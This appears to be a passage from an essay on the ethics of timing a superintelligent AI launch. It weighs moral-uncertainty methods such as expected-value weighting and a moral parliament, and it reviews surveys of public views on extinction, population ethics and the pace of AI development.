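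### Uncertainty about morality itself

Few people are certain which of these views is right. One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. One multiplies an option's value under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, then chooses the option with the highest total. Someone who is 99% confident that only living people count and 1% confident in the total view would then give 10²³ future lives the weight of 10²¹ lives.

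| | Only living people count | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99% | 1% |
| Better option in the ten-year case | Launch now | Wait |
| Expected lives at stake | 190 million | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Confidence multiplied by lives | 188 million | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

Waiting is better by a factof more than 200 billion. Launching now would be better only if the person's confidence in the total view were below about one in 26 trillion. In effect, someone who is almost sure that future people don't matter has to act as if only future people did.

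Weighting each moral theory by its probability lets the theory that assigns the largest values determine the result. Someone might give a one-in-a-million chance to a view on which the future could hold 10³⁸ simulated minds and AI successors would be 1% better than we are. Multiplying it out yields 5 × 10²⁸ in favour of launching now, a billion times the total for waiting. A theory on which violating a right is infinitely bad would outweigh both totals at any probability above zero.

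Greaves and MacAskill face a similar objection, *fanaticism*, about tiny chances of enormous benefits. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, they reply that every way of avoiding fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the chances in their argument may not be so small. The second reply is fair in the ten-year case, where five percentage points is a large change. It doesn't help with moral uncertainty, because neither theory gives a reason to assume that a life has the same value under both. If each theory's best and worst options were instead the same distance apart, the 99% view would easily outweigh the other.

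A *moral parliament* avoids the problem by giving theories votes instead of adding up their stakes. Each theory is given delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. In a parliament of 100, for example, 60 delegates might care only about how long and how well living people live, 39 might defend rights, and one might hold the total view. On a straight choice between launching now and waiting ten years, the 60 would vote to launch, and the total-view delegate would lose despite the 10²³ lives.

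That delegate could still gain something by bargaining, because the total view has little at stake in most other votes. The delegate could offer support on hospitals and pensions in return for a shorter delay. Even by their own reckoning, the 60 would lose nothing from a 90-day delay that lowered the risk from 10% to just under 9.8%. The 39 might join the deal if the delay also gave people time to vote on the launch.

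Rights are less secure in such a parliament than they may seem. If 60 delegates held the total view, they could vote to take the food from seven billion people. The delegates who defend rights would offer almost anything to stop them, but it might not be enough. Requiring a larger majority for such measures would protect the seven billion, but it would give rights a special status that the other delegates never agreed to.

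When critics objected to the assumptions of his timing paper, Bostrom answered that the person-affecting stance might be one caucus in a "moral parliament". One critic thought the stance had no more place in public decisions than a sociopath's indifference to his victims. Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but it does not settle how much weight the stance deserves. A best wait of 8.8 years therefore reflects only the person-affecting stance, before any compromise with other moral views.

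## What people judge when they are asked

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about extinction. Barnett and Häggström have also predicted what most people would say, each to support his own side. Psychologists have tested Parfit's prediction, and pollsters often ask how fast AI should develop. Both groups have done much less to find out whether people would accept a risk to everyone in exchange for longer lives.

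### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the order listed here then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

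Some participants saw one of four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover unless everyone died. The last said that if humanity survived, people would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

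| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used | not used |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not used | not used |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not used | not used |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people recruited mainly through effective altruist channels. The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, including about a third of the students who saw the basic version.

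Most people answered as Parfit expected. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims and overlook what comes later. But in the basic version, people weren't told that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its members. Anyone who assumed that it wouldn't had good reason to think the first difference was greater, even if they cared a lot about the future. The last two versions removed that doubt, which may explain some of the change in the answers.

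The answers are also relevant to the ten-year case. The first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and killing everyone adds 1.6 billion deaths. A person who counts deaths equally and finds the second difference greater must consider the loss of humanity's future at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. In the ten-year case, waiting is the better option if that loss is as bad as 3.8 billion deaths. People who weigh outcomes by their probability should therefore want to wait if they find extinction uniquely bad, and could favour either option if they don't.

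Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that 66% to 70% of participants in the US and China thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. The samples were small, from 143 to 251 people. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two have little to do with the victims, which seems at odds with the 2019 results. Perhaps asking about reasons, like the reminder, makes people think about a future they would otherwise have ignored.

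The median American in these studies put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 other Americans, the median threshold for human extinction was 9.5% in a group that first considered a threat to a city of a million people, and 20% in the other group. Yet the first group was no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education. If stated thresholds change this easily and have so little effect on priorities, we might not learn much about what people would accept by surveying their Faust parameters.

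### Is it good to create happy people?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge the size and welfare of populations. Participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. This is evidence against the idea that people commonly regard a new happy life as neutral. It is weaker evidence against the procreation asymmetry, which is about what people ought to do rather than what makes the world better.

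The 2019 studies found weaker support for creating happy people. When 183 Americans judged whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4.

People also seem to become more cautious when they imagine creating a whole world. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create the world. A future in which 2% of people were unhappy would not meet that ratio. The centre is an advocacy group with a stake in this result, and it acknowledges that nobody has asked the same question about settling space.

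Participants also preferred populations with higher average welfare, even when raising the average meant adding suffering people to an already miserable world. Philosophers usually treat this implication as a reason to reject the view that average welfare determines how good a population is. Caviola and colleagues found that participants more strongly preferred the population with higher total welfare when they had to reflect. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the result about creating people, because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between.

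### Polls on speed and superintelligence

Polls consistently find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Pew Research Center asked one of the more neutral questions in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question in the autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University asked what should happen to the development of powerful AI while people assess its safety, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

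| Poll | Wants less speed | Content with the pace | Wants more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, after the White House safety accord | 77% (30% pause, 47% slow down) | 14% | 5% |

Another 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

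In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup presented slower development as the only drawback of caution. It did not tell respondents that people might die waiting for a cure, which is the harm that Barnett and Bostrom care about most.

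Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) reported an online survey of 1,007 likely voters about a ban on more powerful AI systems that would last until research proved them safe. Only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards, but 63% chose it over no regulation. In September, Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with Sanders and Casar's proposal for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Many of them might have preferred strict standards if offered them.

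In the same institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and this one mentions no downside to waiting. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with enthusiasm for an early launch.

The most detailed survey on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, perhaps within weeks of reaching expert level. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. This summary of the two sides is balanced, but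 the full description probably made the technology more alarming than the word "AI" alone would have.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all. That figure combines 30% who said it should never be built with about 34% who would allow it after proof of safety. Respondents also rated several policies separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% therefore supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the other policy allows.

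More recently, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligence. People give milder answers to questions about AI in general. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, though some of them may have been thinking of chatbots.

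Bostrom's account of people's interests implies that old and poor people should be the most in favor of fast AI development. There is little sign of this in the polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The AP-NORC poll found the opposite pattern, with more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause was one of the three most popular policies among households earning under $50,000, but not among those earning over $100,000. Older and poorer people may doubt that AI would extend their lives, or may care more about their grandchildren. We can't tell from these surveys which explanation is right.

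### Two untested predictions

No published study seems to have tested either Barnett's prediction or Häggström's. Barnett expects most people to choose his century of utopia followed by aliens over two brutal years followed by new humans. He accepts that people may have some preference for humanity's survival, but thinks they care far more about themselves and their families. As evidence, he points to how they spend their time and money.

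Some survey results seem to support him. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least.

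However, extinction would kill people's families too, so ignoring the threat doesn't show that they value their children above the species. They may not really believe in the threat, or may avoid thinking about death. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much people value the survival of humanity.

We can't learn much from Barnett's scenarios either, because one of them also offers far longer and happier lives. He admits that they do not apply directly to AI, so researchers could add a version in which the successors are AI systems that killed everyone.

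Häggström, by contrast, predicts that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to testing this. In it, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to. At least 24% accepted both reasons, so a fair number of people see the choice as a dilemma. But the survey had no question about how large a risk they would take. The wording may also have confused some respondents, since 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build the technology. A few of them may have meant only that extinction is bad.

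In the same survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. The two questions concern different systems, but the gap between 83% and 58% suggests that cures may appeal to more people than an end to death. If so, Häggström chose the version of the trade that people are most likely to reject. More people might accept a 1% risk to everyone in exchange for curing a parent's dementia than for 1,000 years of life.

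A fair test would vary both the benefit and the risk, tell people how many are likely to die without the technology, and let them choose to wait. The majority answer could easily change if the question used Bostrom's comparison with surgery instead of Häggström's talk of an apocalypse, even if the probabilities were the same.

### Moral evidence and signs of consent

Surveys can show that a philosopher is wrong about what most people think, but it is harder to say whether they can show who is right about the ethics. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and people's intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. That depends partly on why people have the intuitions. If someone thinks extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction because they didn't think about later generations, their answer is weak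 evidence against longtermism. It is stronger evidence if they considered those generations and still gave the same answer.

After the reminder about the long term, the British participants split evenly, and most Americans still disagreed with Parfit. These results are too close to give either side much support. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In both countries, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that careful thought might lead more people to accept Parfit's view, but doing well on such puzzles does not by itself show moral insight.

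A moral judgement seems to deserve more weight when it survives changes in wording and further reflection. The judgement that extinction would be bad meets this standard fairly well, since most participants in several samples and two countries shared it. The preference for adding suffering people to a miserable world meets it poorly. Neither result helps much with questions about rights, because the catastrophes in these experiments happen without anyone launching anything. Even complete agreement about how bad the outcomes are would leave open whether developers may risk causing them.

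People's answers also matter if a launch needs their consent. A patient who refuses surgery because she misunderstood the odds has still refused, and the surgeon should explain the odds again instead of operating. When 77% of Americans want to pause or slow AI and 5% want to speed it up, developers can hardly claim the public has agreed to acceleration.

Even a poll with the opposite result would not amount to consent, because a few thousand respondents can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. Most of these questions also didn't specify how large the risk was, and nearly all the respondents were American. People may not want to decide the matter themselves, either. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents most often chose scientific organisations and government regulators, and the companies building it came fourth.

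Much of the opposition could turn into agreement if the risk fell far enough. About a third of those respondents would allow superhuman AI once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Neither a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone nor one with a 5% chance after a ten-year wait would meet that condition.
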